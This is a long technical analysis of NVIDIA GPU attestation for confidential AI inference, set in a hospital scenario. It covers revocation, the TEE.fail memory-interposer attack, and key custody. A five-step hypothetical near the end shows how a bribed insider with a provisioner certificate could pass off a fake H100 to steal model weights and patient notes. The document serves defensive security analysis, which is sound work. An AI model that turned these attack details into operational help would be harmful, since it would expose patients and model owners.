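The revocation response from September 2024 was valid for 24 hours. A verifier with a one-hour limit on reusing responses would request a new one after an hour, while one with a week-long limit would do so after 24 hours, when the response expired. If NVIDIA still uses the same validity period, a site that is offline for more than a day would run out of valid responses.

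Trust Outpost is NVIDIA's product for such sites. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes it as a server on the customer's premises that caches manifests and OCSP data, available only by agreement with NVIDIA. Subscribers download it as a ready-made container with its source code, according to NVIDIA's *Trust Outpost (Optional)*. These pages don't explain how a disconnected network gets fresh OCSP responses. Someone could carry them in every day, NVIDIA could issue responses that stay valid longer, or the verifier could accept expired ones. The last two would let a stolen GPU identity remain usable for longer.

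The GitHub request concerns the same gap. The requester wanted to avoid calling NRAS each time a program started, but found no recommended refresh interval for cached data and no guidance on who should control the cache. Control matters because an operator who runs the cache can keep serving old answers for as long as the verifier will accept them.

### Outages

NVIDIA's public status page lists NRAS, OCSP and the manifest service separately, as parts of its NGC cloud platform. Pingoru's *NVIDIA NGC Outage History*, which draws on that page, lists 14 NGC outages since 17 July 2025. They lasted 70 hours and 53 minutes in total, an average of about five hours each.

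NGC includes many unrelated products, so the figure doesn't measure how often attestation fails. For example, a 47-minute outage on 29 April 2026 affected a private store for software. Outages of NGC's core services are more worrying, because customers create their attestation keys through NGC and a core failure could interfere with setting up a new system. Pingoru's *NVIDIA NGC incident* (2024) records a core outage of 7 hours and 42 minutes on 28 and 29 October 2024, and Pingoru's *NVIDIA NGC incident* (2026) records another of 1 hour and 9 minutes on 27 April 2026, which also affected the software catalogue. Neither report lists an attestation service as affected.

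### When no answer arrives

If the OCSP service doesn't respond, the hospital's software can either accept the GPU anyway (failing open) or reject it (failing closed). NVIDIA's kit allows either, because it has separate codes for a server error and a bad status. A programmer could easily decide to treat a server error as temporary and accept the GPU.

It would be a mistake for the hospital's software to accept a GPU when it can't reach the OCSP service. The operator controls the network connection, so an operator with a revoked GPU identity can block every query to the service. The software would then treat the blocked queries as an outage and send the patient notes. Revocation checks would still catch faulty equipment run by honest operators, but not the malicious operators that confidential computing is supposed to stop.

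Failing closed means that an outage at NVIDIA or an expired API key can stop the hospital's summaries even when nothing is wrong with its GPU. The operator can also stop them deliberately by blocking the queries, but the threat model excludes denial of service.

Failing closed doesn't protect against a stale answer, because the answer still looks valid. Without a nonce, the verifier can only detect staleness from the time written in the answer, so it has to know the correct time. A CVM often takes the date from its host when it starts. An operator who set that date back could make last month's "good" look current, unless the CVM got the time from a source the operator can't alter.

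Caching is a reasonable compromise for work that has to continue through a short outage. The hospital could require a response with a nonce before it sends anything to a new CVM, and let a CVM that has already passed continue for a few hours if NVIDIA's service stops responding. If NVIDIA revoked the GPU's certificate during those hours, the hospital would keep sending notes to that CVM until the time ran out.

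## Tying the GPU's evidence to the machine that uses it

A valid report and a fresh OCSP answer show that a genuine GPU with approved firmware exists somewhere. The hospital also needs to know that this GPU is the one that will process its notes. Software inside the CVM can confirm this fairly well, but the hospital is outside the machine, so it has to rely on that software and on the CPU that protects it.

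### How the driver and the GPU agree on keys

The driver and the GPU set up their SPDM session early in the boot, before the GSP's resource manager starts. Gu and colleagues place the GPU's side of the exchange in the GSP. Under the SPDM standard, the exchange works like this:

1. The driver requests the GPU's certificate chain.
2. The driver picks a secret number, computes a public number from it and sends the public one.
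3. The GPU does the same, and it signs a record of the exchange that includes both public numbers.
4. Each side combines its own secret with the other's public number, which gives both the same master secret.
5. Each side sends a short code computed from that secret, to confirm that the keys match.

As an example with small numbers, suppose 5 and 23 are public. The driver's secret is 7, so its public number is 17, the remainder when 5⁷ is divided by 23. The GPU's secret is 10, so its public number is 9, calculated the same way. The driver then divides 9⁷ by 23, the GPU divides 17¹⁰ by 23, and both get a remainder of 4. An eavesdropper who has seen 17 and 9 would need one of the secrets to get the 4, and nobody can work out the secrets when the numbers are as large as those used in practice.

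Suppose the operator sits between the driver and the GPU with the secret 3 and sends the public number 10 to both. The driver computes 14 and the GPU computes 16. The operator can compute both numbers, so it could decrypt each patient note and encrypt it again for the GPU. The signature in step 3 prevents this. The GPU signed a record containing 10 and 9, but the driver's record contains 17 and 10, so the signature doesn't match and the driver ends the session.

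The GPU signs with the key certified by the last certificate in its chain, which on an H100 is the AK. By checking the signature, the driver confirms that the holder of this AK is at the other end. The driver accepts any certificate chain, so the verifier has to check that the holder is an NVIDIA product. If both checks pass, software in the CVM can establish that only the attested GPU can decrypt what the driver sends. This holds even if the operator reroutes the traffic to a GPU in another rack.

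Asad and Grunseid write that the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain validates. Gu and colleagues traced a different order on the H100, in which the keys exist before the verifier runs and the ready state blocks work in the meantime.

The driver and the GPU derive separate keys from the master secret for each channel and direction, and encrypt patient notes with these keys, never with the master secret itself. CENSUS counted 112 key slots in the driver, 44 of them in use: six for the GSP, six for SEC2 and 32 for the copy engines, which move data between the CPU's memory and the GPU's. Each slot also holds a starting value for the encryption, so that two identical notes don't produce the same ciphertext on the PCIe link.

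### What the hospital can see from outside

The hospital gets separate evidence about the CPU, which on an Intel machine is a TDX quote. The CVM produces a local report, and the Quoting Enclave, a small protected program outside the CVM, signs it. The quote contains measurements of the CVM's firmware and boot software, along with 64 bytes that software in the CVM can set to any value. A certification key unique to the processor authenticates the key that signs quotes, and Intel issues a certificate for the certification key.

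Intel describes the CPU's and the GPU's protected environments as independent. The quote has no built-in field for a GPU, and the GPU's report doesn't identify a CPU or a CVM. If the hospital received a quote from one machine and a GPU report from another, every signature would still be valid.

When CENSUS tested early-access machines on Google Cloud in April 2025, compatibility problems kept Intel's combined attestation of CPU and GPU from working there. To link the GPU's attestation to the confidential virtual machine (CVM), CENSUS wrote its own server to run inside the CVM. The client sent a nonce, and the server generated a certificate for encrypted connections and put the nonce and a hash of the certificate into the CVM's quote. The client checked the quote to confirm that the certificate belonged to the CVM, then requested the GPU's attestation over a connection secured with that certificate.

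The server checked that confidential mode was on, devtools mode was off and the GPU was ready. It then obtained a token from NRAS and passed it to the client, which later uploaded its work over the same connection. The client could verify the token, but it had to rely on the server to establish that the GPU was attached to this CVM. The server also chose the nonce for the GPU, so the client couldn't independently check whether the report was new. The method is sound if and only if the client has checked the measurements of the server's code in the quote.

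Other systems put the GPU's evidence inside the CPU's. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network that rents out many owners' machines, and it places the NVIDIA report in the part of the TDX quote that the CVM can fill. That field is 64 bytes, and the hashes in a GPU report alone take up 3,072 bytes, so the field can only hold a hash of the report. *C8s* (2026), a design for running containers on confidential machines, includes the GPU's evidence in a combined report for each machine.

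Nesting shows that software in the CVM had a particular GPU report when it requested the quote, but not where the software got the report. For that, the hospital again has to trust the measured code in the CVM.

### Putting the CVM's key in the GPU's nonce

The hospital can get a stronger link by controlling what the GPU signs. Suppose the CVM generates a key pair for its connection with the hospital, and the GPU's nonce is computed as follows:

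GPU nonce = SHA-256(hospital's nonce ‖ CVM's public key)

A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long, which is the length NVIDIA's software requires. The CVM then fills the 64 bytes in its quote with a longer hash:

quote data = SHA-512(hospital's nonce ‖ CVM's public key ‖ GPU report)

The hospital recomputes both values. If a dishonest host substitutes a report that some GPU made yesterday, it won't match the hospital's nonce, and a report made for another customer's CVM won't match the public key. The host could have a different genuine GPU sign the correct nonce, because neither input is secret, but that report wouldn't match the hash in the quote. The host can't change the quote without the CPU's signing key. It also can't make the CVM's driver accept a report from the wrong GPU, because the driver requests the report from the GPU with which it has established shared keys.

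This works against a host that controls everything except the inside of the CPU and GPU. It depends completely on the quote being true.

### TEE.fail

In October 2025, *TEE.fail*, a paper by Chuang, Seto and colleagues from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, showed that someone with physical access to a server could forge that quote. The team built an interposer that sits between the server's processor and its DDR5 memory, the current type, and recorded the encrypted data passing through. The equipment cost less than $1,000. The paper cites earlier work that put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000.

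The attack relies on a weakness in how Intel and AMD servers encrypt memory. The same data written to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Suppose a program stores either "yes" or "no" at one address, and an observer learns that the ciphertext 8f appeared when the answer was "yes". The observer can then recognise every later "yes" at that address without breaking the encryption. When a program makes a digital signature, the values it reads from memory depend on its secret numbers, so an observer who recognises enough of those values can work out the private key.

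Intel's older protection for personal computers didn't have this weakness, but it covered at most 512 MB of memory. Intel moved to the simpler encryption so that servers could protect up to 1 TB.

The team obtained different results on the three companies' products:

| Target | What the researchers showed |
|---|---|
| Intel SGX and TDX | They extracted a processor's certification key from a machine with Intel's "UpToDate" status, and could then sign quotes for CVMs that didn't exist |
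| AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 processors | They extracted signing keys from OpenSSL running inside a CVM, with AMD's newer Ciphertext Hiding protection on |
| NVIDIA confidential computing | They passed off a genuine GPU attestation from another computer as their own |

SGX is Intel's older technology for protecting individual programs. TDX relies on it to protect the programs that hold the keys for signing quotes. With the extracted key, which certifies a processor's quotes, the researchers could put any measurements into a quote and a verifier would accept it.

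For the NVIDIA result, Chuang and colleagues attacked two applications built on dstack, Phala Network's software kit for running containers in TDX. One application hosts programming notebooks, and the other is a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA attestation while running with no hardware protection. Someone using the language model would have seen a successful check even though the operator could have read every prompt.

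SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* quotes the researchers as saying that their attack "also breaks GPU attestation". The claim is fair for the system as a whole, but they didn't extract an NVIDIA key or forge a GPU report. They used a genuine report that accurately described a GPU in another machine. The same interposer couldn't read the H100's working memory, which is inside the chip's package.

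The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory. The attack needs physical access and control of the server's operating system, which rules out most outside hackers. But the operator, whom the hospital worries about most, has both. An attacker could also buy a suitable server, extract its key at leisure and use that key to forge quotes elsewhere.

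### How the chip makers replied

Intel's notice *TEE.fail* (28 October 2025) treats physical interposer attacks as outside the scope of Intel's protection and refers to the company's earlier statements on similar attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, published the same day, announces no plans for mitigations because AMD also considers such attacks out of scope. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel also indicated that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption in existing processors.

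NVIDIA's response is less well documented. CyberInsider reported that the researchers notified the vendors between April and August 2025 and that the vendors acknowledged the findings. SecurityWeek mentioned advisories from Intel and AMD but none from NVIDIA.

NVIDIA's white paper includes interposers in its threat model, and the encrypted PCIe traffic withstands them. But the data also passes through the CPU's memory, where Intel and AMD exclude interposers from their threat models. A customer who read only NVIDIA's document could easily think the whole machine was protected against interposers.

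### Why the nonce fails against a forged quote

The two-hash method doesn't help against an attacker who can sign quotes. The table compares what happens to each of the hospital's checks.

| Hospital's check | Dishonest host without a CPU key | Attacker with a stolen CPU key |
|---|---|---|
| The quote's signature is valid | Only a quote from a real CVM passes | A forged quote passes |
| The quote lists the approved software | The software must actually be running | The attacker writes in the expected measurements |
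| The GPU's nonce contains the public key in the quote | A report made for another CVM fails | The attacker uses its own public key in both places |
| The GPU's report is genuine | A fake GPU fails | A real GPU elsewhere supplies the report |

The GPU signs whatever 32-byte nonce it receives. It has no way to check whether the nonce came from a CVM in the same server or from an attacker's program running outside any protected environment. In the second case, both hashes still match, so the hospital encrypts its notes to the attacker's key, and the attacker can read them without sending any patient data to the borrowed GPU.

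The hospital could avoid this dependence on the CPU if it encrypted its notes directly to a key inside the GPU. In current systems, though, the notes have to pass through the CVM first.

### Direct links between CVM and GPU

Normally, no device can access the CVM's private memory, not even an attested GPU. The driver therefore encrypts data and copies it to a bounce buffer, an area of memory outside the CVM's protection. The GPU fetches the data from there and decrypts it. It returns results the same way.

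Two additions to the PCIe standard allow a direct connection between the GPU and a confidential virtual machine (CVM). Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts the link in hardware at both ends. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) controls which devices a CVM admits. Trusted firmware on the CPU collects the device's certificates and measurements over SPDM, and the device locks its configuration. Software in the CVM then accepts or rejects the device. An accepted GPU can read and write the CVM's private memory without a bounce buffer. If the host tampers with the locked configuration, the GPU leaves its running state and loses that access.

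A TDISP connection should make confidential mode faster, because the driver no longer has to encrypt and copy everything. It also ties the GPU to the CPU more securely, because the CPU's hardware enforces which GPU belongs to which CVM. But a remote user would still learn about the pairing from the CPU's evidence, so someone with a stolen CPU key could forge evidence of a TDISP connection too. IDE doesn't prevent the key from being stolen, because it encrypts the PCIe link and TEE.fail targets the memory modules.

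NVIDIA advertises Blackwell as capable of this kind of direct connection, but the documented installations still use bounce buffers. *Confidential AI with GPU Acceleration* describes a reference design that Intel and NVIDIA validated with Canonical. The design sends data through encrypted bounce buffers on the B200 and B300 as well as the H100 and H200. Gu and colleagues found direct connections disabled or unavailable on their H100 system.

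### A combined result for Azure

Staff at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA have proposed a common format for the results of checking a TDX machine and its GPUs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Their draft, *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), defines one token with separate parts for the CPU, the CVM's software and each GPU. The token also includes a temporary key that a relying party can use to encrypt its secrets.

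The "ear_all_submods_bound" field matters most for the binding problem. A verifier sets it to "true", "false" or "unknown", depending on whether it can prove that all the parts belong together. The field is optional, and the draft doesn't specify how a verifier should decide the value, so two verifiers could both return "true" after quite different checks.

The draft assumes that the set of components stays the same after setup. If someone adds a GPU to a running machine, the system has to block it, because the token describes the machine only as it was when the verifier collected the evidence. The draft also assumes that GPUs don't share confidential data over NVLink, so its current form doesn't suit a large model spread over eight connected GPUs.

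Another field gives the purpose of the GPU's evidence. A GPU can produce evidence for an operator's routine inventory check as well as for a CVM, and this field lets the hospital reject a result made for the wrong purpose. The draft mentions TDISP as a possible mode, while its sample token has the value "CC-Bounce-Buffer".

The sample also shows why a relying party should check more than the overall result. The overall status is "affirming", the draft's term for a positive verdict, and the binding field is "true". But the CPU's security status is "OutOfDate", with two Intel advisories, and the GPU's fuses and some of its firmware are listed as having no matching reference values. The sample was evidently pieced together from several sources as an illustration, because it identifies the same GPU as both a Blackwell GB100 and a Hopper GH100. Even so, a hospital that wants to reject outdated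 CPUs would have to write that rule itself.

One field records whether the firmware hashes in the GPU's certificates match NVIDIA's manifest. It would close a gap in the H100 checks and could expose the thief from the "hello" example.

The document is an individual proposal with no formal standing at the IETF, and the May 2026 version expires on 22 November 2026. A common format would save customers from writing separate code for each verifier. But it can't help a verifier detect a forged quote, because the verifier would receive the same convincing evidence as before.

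### Proving who holds the machine

If the CPU's evidence is reliable only when nobody can attach an interposer, the hospital needs to know who has physical access to the server. A quote identifies the processor but not its location. Several schemes add a statement in which an organisation confirms that the processor is in its care.

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes the simplest version. Every recent server processor with these protections has a unique chip ID, which appears in its evidence or in the maker's certificates. A cloud company records the IDs of its machines and signs a certificate for each one. The hospital checks the quote as usual, then checks that the chip ID matches a certificate from the cloud company. On a TDX machine, this added about 5 milliseconds.

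The check also works against an attacker who has stolen a certification key. Intel's certificate ties that key to the chip ID of the processor it came from. If the attacker extracted the key from a second-hand server, the forged quote carries that processor's chip ID, and the cloud company has never signed a certificate for that ID.

In Intel's version, Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE), a machine's owner signs an identifier that also appears in Intel's certificate. AMD can give a registered cloud company a signing key, so that reports from the company's machines show who runs them. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn et al., 2025) goes further with Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which matches the CVM's measurements against those of a TPM that the cloud company has certified. On bare-metal machines, DCEA can also check the hypervisor.

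| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limits | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's provider key (VLEK) | AMD, for a registered cloud company | SEV-SNP only, and meant for cloud companies | Part of AMD's firmware specification |
| Intel POE | The machine's owner | SGX and TDX only; doesn't check the host's software | Ships with Intel's attestation software |
| DCEA | The cloud company, through a TPM | Needs a TPM and more integration | Prototype on Google Cloud |
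| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | Doesn't check the host's software | Open-source prototype |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations, through a shared registry | Costly registration and a majority vote | Several blockchain projects are adopting such checks |

Blockchain projects have moved quickly since TEE.fail because many of them let anyone join with their own hardware, so the person with physical access may be an anonymous stranger. Chuang and colleagues report that such projects have begun to check location or accept only listed processors. The decentralised computing network described earlier instead requires all attestation requests for a virtual machine to come from one IP address. That makes it harder to copy the machine elsewhere, but an operator who keeps a computer at the original address could forward the traffic.

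Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach's *Mind the Gap* identifies a weakness that POE and DCEA share. A dishonest employee could remove a listed server from the building, and the server would keep passing verification until its certificate expired or the cloud company updated its records. Sakurai's scheme lets the organisation itself revoke a certificate, but somebody still has to notice that the server is gone. An attacker might also have extracted a processor's key before the cloud company bought the processor. Sakurai considers this case out of scope but suggests that the company reset the machine's platform data when the machine arrives.

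All five schemes provide evidence about the CPU's side of the machine, which supports the GPU's evidence indirectly. If nobody has tampered with the CPU, the hospital can trust the quote, and therefore what the CVM's software reports about which GPU it is using. A cloud company could make the link more direct by listing the GPUs installed beside each CPU. A report from a GPU in another building would then fail the check, even with a perfectly forged quote.

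These schemes make the hospital rely on the operator's guards, locks and inventory, even though it chose confidential computing so that it wouldn't need to trust the operator. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a large cloud company would lose far more in reputation than it could gain by attacking its own servers. That argument is reasonable for the company, but less reassuring about a single technician who has a grudge or has been bribed. Proof of location is most useful when the hospital trusts a well-known cloud company and wants to be sure its notes go there.

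### Connections to the wrong machine

Even if the evidence from both chips is sound, the hospital has to be sure that its encrypted connection ends at the machine that produced the evidence. Attested TLS, a version of the protocol that protects web traffic, tries to ensure this by tying the attestation to the connection. CENSUS did something similar by putting a hash of its server's certificate into the quote.

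In July 2026, SC Media UK's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reported that researchers had tested seven ways of tying evidence to the machine that uses it, and that none prevented relay attacks. A client could verify a legitimate server and then send its data to a malicious one. The problem affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. One of the flaws, CVE-2026-33697, was rated high severity.

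Sakurai sees less risk. If the quote includes the server's certificate, as in the CENSUS design, a relay succeeds only when the attacker has the matching private key or can forge quotes. A design that puts only a nonce in the quote is much weaker. A diversion attack steers the client to a second machine running identical software. By Sakurai's reasoning, this is dangerous mainly when the attacker has physical access to the second machine, and checking which organisation holds it would catch that.

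The published flaw matters to anyone who uses a GPU through a CVM, even though it isn't in NVIDIA's hardware. A diverted connection exposes the notes on the wrong server before any of them reach a GPU, so attesting the GPU more thoroughly wouldn't help.

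## What confidential AI inference inherits from NVIDIA's key custody

Attestation protects data only if somebody withholds the data until the check passes. In the hospital's case, the company that licenses the model withholds the decryption key for the weights, and the hospital withholds its patient notes. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* treats model confidentiality and data confidentiality as separate aspects of the problem. The decisions to release the key and the notes both depend on a series of signatures, and NVIDIA holds many of the signing keys.

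### Releasing the key

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the procedure for model weights. The model company builds and signs the CVM's system image, encrypts the weights, and writes a policy that sets the conditions for decrypting them. It puts the key and the policy in a key management system, a server that stores keys and controls access to them. The operator then configures the host and the GPU and starts the CVM from the company's image.

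Next, a verifier sends the CVM a new nonce. Software in the CVM collects evidence about the CPU, the GPU and the image, all tied to that nonce. If the verifier accepts the evidence, the key broker confirms the requester's identity and sends the key into the CVM over a secure channel. The CVM decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts accepting requests. The hospital's own software can check the same evidence before it sends the first note.

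| Condition for releasing the key | Whose signature it relies on |
|---|---|
| The CVM runs the approved image on a genuine CPU | Intel's or AMD's |
| The GPU is genuine | NVIDIA's root, model and provisioner CAs |
| The report is new and came from that GPU | The GPU's own, made with the AK |
| NVIDIA has not revoked any of its certificates | NVIDIA's OCSP service |
| The measurements are correct | NVIDIA's manifest signers |
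| The GPU refused unapproved firmware when it started | NVIDIA's firmware signer |

Instead of doing most of these checks itself, a customer can check the signature on an NRAS token. NVIDIA's *Attestation*, part of its reference design for confidential containers, describes a setup in which a key broker called Trustee sends GPU evidence to NRAS by default. A model company that keeps this setting relies on NVIDIA for both the verdict and everything the verdict is based on.

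NVIDIA's keys can't ensure that the decryption key reaches the right program inside the CVM. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes this problem in c8s, the company's system for running containers. A CVM's attestation covers what the CPU measures at launch. Containers start later, and those on the same machine share an attestation, so any of them could have requested another's key. The company had to add a separate identity for each container's code. A container that runs a different image, or the approved image with different settings, now gets the encrypted weights but no key.

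NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* puts a "key-release authority" in charge of the reference values, the verifier's policy and the key server. A compromised administrator there could also bypass the conditions by loosening the policy and releasing the weights to an ordinary server without any NVIDIA signature. The document lists such an administrator among the threats the system doesn't cover.

The same list includes a malicious image from the model company, an application that logs its users' prompts, and physical attack. Listing physical attack is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's white paper, which includes interposers in its threat model.

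### Three services that rely on NVIDIA's GPUs

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles Apple Intelligence requests too demanding for the user's device. It originally ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. In June 2026, Apple announced that it was extending the service to Google Cloud, using Intel CPUs, Google's Titan security chip and NVIDIA GPUs, which NVIDIA identifies as Blackwell models. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that the rollout was still a preview.

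Apple writes in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it doesn't rely solely on confidential computing to stop attacks by people with privileged access outside the CVM. It counts every component, from firmware to application, as part of what users have to trust, and applies its transparency rules to all of them. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) add in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Apple and Google wrote open-source host software so that outsiders could inspect it.

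Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the service, so it can add entries but can't quietly change old ones. According to Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers*, attestation of sensitive components relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. InfoQ interprets this as a design that would survive the compromise of any single vendor.

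If the GPUs count as sensitive components, a thief with NVIDIA's provisioner key couldn't add a fake GPU with that key alone. The ledger would also help if users' devices refuse hardware that isn't in it, because the thief would have to get the fake GPU listed, and an auditor could find the entry later.

*Security Model*, by Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, acknowledges that some firmware from the hardware vendor and the cloud company is closed-source, and that customers trust it as part of the vendor's root of trust. Attestation can show that this firmware is genuine and which version it is, but customers can't audit it as they can Cohere's own open code.

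Cohere's customers check a result from Intel Trust Authority before they send any data. If Cohere uses Intel's default route for GPU evidence, its customers also depend on NRAS's signing key, even though the token they receive comes from Intel.

Phala, whose software kit the TEE.fail researchers attacked, offers models through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many providers. Phala's *GPU TEEs is Alive on OpenRouter* tells customers that they can submit the GPU's report to NVIDIA's attestation service themselves. Customers who do this rely on NVIDIA rather than Phala for the verdict.

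Phala also says the report includes hashes of the loaded model code, but NVIDIA's published list of measurements includes no customer programs.

### What a thief could do with each key

The table assumes that a thief can use one of the keys and that the verifier works as designed. Its last column draws on NVIDIA's white papers and attestation guides. NVIDIA (2026) gives locations for the CA keys behind the TPMs in its switch trays, but not for those behind its GPUs. NVIDIA also says that a Blackwell GPU never exposes its fused key to software, firmware or the host.

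| Private key | What its holder could make a verifier accept | What else the attacker would need | What NVIDIA has disclosed about its protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU's DIK | A program posing as that GPU | Control of a host | It sits in fuses, and NVIDIA destroys outside copies |
| Provisioner CA | Any number of GPUs that don't exist | Control of a host | No location for GPUs; similar CAs for TPMs are at factories |
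| Root CA | New false CAs, and false GPUs below them | Control of a host | A central service manages the TPM root; no location for GPUs |
| Firmware | A real GPU running malicious code | A way to load the code and hide its measurements | No location |
| Manifest | A real GPU with the wrong firmware or settings | A way to deliver the forged manifest, and a flaw to exploit | Its root is separate from the GPU identity root; no location |
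| Revocation status | A certificate that NVIDIA has revoked | The private key behind that certificate, and control of the network | The H100 signing certificate in NVIDIA's example lasted three years; no location |
| NRAS token | A pass for any GPU, real or not | Control of a host, and a customer who accepts NRAS tokens | NRAS runs in a cloud enclave, but its tokens carry no evidence of this |

The root key would be the hardest to replace after a theft. NVIDIA can revoke a provisioner certificate through OCSP, but verifiers trust the root because they hold their own copy of its certificate. Every customer would have to replace that copy.

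If a thief used a stolen firmware key to sign malicious code, the GPU would still measure that code, and the result wouldn't match NVIDIA's manifest. The thief could get around this by also stealing a manifest key, or by altering the part of the firmware that writes the report so that it lists the approved hashes. The firmware hash in the AK's certificate might reveal the alteration, but only to a verifier that compared the hash with an approved value.

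### A false GPU with a genuine certificate

Nobody has to steal a key to misuse it. Suppose one of the operator's technicians bribes a person who can use a provisioner CA, and that person signs a single certificate. The CA's private key never leaves its vault. The technician then proceeds in five steps:

1. The technician generates a 384-bit key pair on a laptop, and the provisioner CA certifies the public half as the DIK of an H100. The certificate has the same serial number as a real H100's, so NVIDIA's OCSP service answers "good".
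2. The laptop uses this false DIK to certify an AK, copying the firmware identifier from a real GPU's certificate.
3. The technician starts the hospital's CVM on a genuine CPU, but sets up the host so that the CVM finds the technician's program where the GPU should be.
4. The verifier sends its nonce. The program copies the expected hashes from NVIDIA's manifests into a report, adds the nonce and signs the report with the AK.
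5. The key broker releases the key to the weights. The CVM decrypts them and sends them to the program, encrypted with a session key that the program shares. The patient notes follow.

The chain has five certificates and ends at NVIDIA's real root, and all the evidence about the CPU is true. The two-hash method from the previous section doesn't detect the false GPU, because the CVM did request the report from the device with which it shares keys. A registry of processor locations doesn't detect it either, because the server is in the right building. NRAS would also pass the false GPU, since it runs the same checks.

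The technician's main difficulty is making the program imitate an H100 well enough for NVIDIA's driver to start it. The kernel driver is open source, though, so the technician can study which replies it requires. To return correct results, the program could pass the decrypted work to a real GPU with confidential mode switched off. A thief who wanted only the weights could skip that step, because the CVM sends the weights before it needs any results.

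If NVIDIA later discovered the fraud, revoking the false certificate by its serial number would also disable the genuine GPU with the same number. Revoking the provisioner CA would disable every GPU it had certified.

### Does everything rest on NVIDIA?

In the bribery case, one misused NVIDIA key and control of a host were enough to expose both the weights and the notes. An attacker who can forge the CPU's evidence, as in TEE.fail, can also expose them without any of NVIDIA's keys, by borrowing a report from a genuine GPU. A corrupt key-release administrator can expose them without using a GPU at all.

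The hospital is safe only if all of these parts hold, so most of the risk comes from the weakest one. Suppose the CPU side has a 5% chance of failing in a given year and NVIDIA's signing system a 0.5% chance, independently of each other. The chance that at least one fails is

1 − 0.95 × 0.995 ≈ 5.5%

Perfect key custody at NVIDIA would only reduce this to 5%. The figures are invented to illustrate why NVIDIA's custody matters most to customers who have already dealt with the weaker parts.

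The hospital already has to trust NVIDIA's intentions, because NVIDIA designed the chip and could have hidden a backdoor in its boot ROM. Relying on NVIDIA to guard keys means trusting its security too, since even an honest company can lose a key to a thief or employ someone who takes bribes.

The two kinds of trust also differ in how long they last. Nobody can change the boot ROM in the hospital's H100 after the chip leaves the factory, so a ROM that was sound at that point stays sound. Anyone holding a provisioner key can certify new fake GPUs for as long as verifiers trust the certificate chain. The GPU certificates in Intel's Blackwell sample effectively never expire.

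This contrast is weaker for firmware, because NVIDIA still signs new versions for chips it has already sold. But a new version shows up in the measurements, and the hospital can refuse it. The standard certificate check gives the hospital no comparable way to refuse a newly certified GPU.

The attacker's need for a place in the data path is a more substantial limit. A criminal abroad who copied a provisioner key couldn't read any notes with the key alone. The criminal would also have to take over a host and have either a genuine CVM there or a forged quote. The operator already has the host and the genuine CVM, and lacks only the false certificate. Since confidential computing exists mainly to guard against the operator, this limit should reassure the hospital less than it would someone worried about outside hackers.

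An attacker with physical access to a server may also find it cheaper to attack the hardware than to bribe someone at NVIDIA. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by someone at the blockchain company Ritual, estimates that TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes with inexpensive equipment. WireTap, a related attack on servers with older DDR4 memory, took under 45 minutes.

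The same attack is much harder in a large cloud company's data centre, where the attacker has to get equipment past armed guards and biometric locks, attach it to a live machine and retrieve the data, and several people may notice. It also yields only one processor's key, whereas a provisioner key works on any host whose customers accept its chain. The interposer is therefore the bigger worry for a marketplace of anonymous machines, while NVIDIA's keys make up a larger share of the remaining risk for a hospital using a well-guarded cloud.

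Without a key or an interposer, a dishonest host can still learn about patterns of activity, though not the patient notes themselves. Gu and colleagues found that the driver and the GPU encrypt the contents of commands but leave most of the accompanying details, such as queue positions, readable. The host can use these details to follow when commands run, and it might be able to reorder, repeat or drop the commands. Large transfers also take measurably longer than small ones, which could reveal their size.

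Governments might also be able to obtain the keys. The Ritual essay speculates that Intel and AMD keep the root key material for their processors and could have to hand it over in response to a national security letter, a US government demand for records that forbids the recipient to disclose the demand. The government issued more than 11,000 of these letters in 2023.

The argument applies only partly to NVIDIA. If NVIDIA destroys its copies of each DIK, as Nertney wrote, it has no GPU private keys to surrender. But it holds the CA keys, and anyone who obtained one could certify a fake GPU as genuine. Whether a demand for records could extend to a signing key is a separate legal question.

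### What customers can do now

The hospital can run the verifier on its own computer so that it no longer depends on the NRAS token key. The hospital still depends on NVIDIA's CAs, manifests and OCSP responses, and a local verifier would accept the technician's fake GPU just as NRAS would.

The hospital can also pin versions by accepting only the driver and VBIOS versions it has chosen and keeping its own copies of their manifests. A forged manifest then can't replace the saved one, and the hospital decides when to accept new firmware. But it has to follow NVIDIA's security notices and change versions when NVIDIA fixes a flaw. Pinning doesn't expose the false GPU either, because the technician's program can report whichever version the hospital has pinned.

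A hospital would detect a false certificate if it enrolled particular GPUs and rejected all others, even those with valid NVIDIA certificates. For each enrolled GPU, it should record the public half of the device identity key (DIK), which is in the device identity certificate. A serial number isn't enough, because a forger can copy it into a false certificate. A forger can also copy the public key, but can't use it without the private key. A list of attestation keys (AKs) could go out of date after a firmware update.

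Suppose the hospital leases a server with eight H100s for two years and records their public keys in the first week. If the technician connects the false GPU in the ninth month, the hospital rejects it because its key isn't on the list, even though its certificate chain is valid. To pass this check, the technician would have to extract the DIK from one of the eight real cards.

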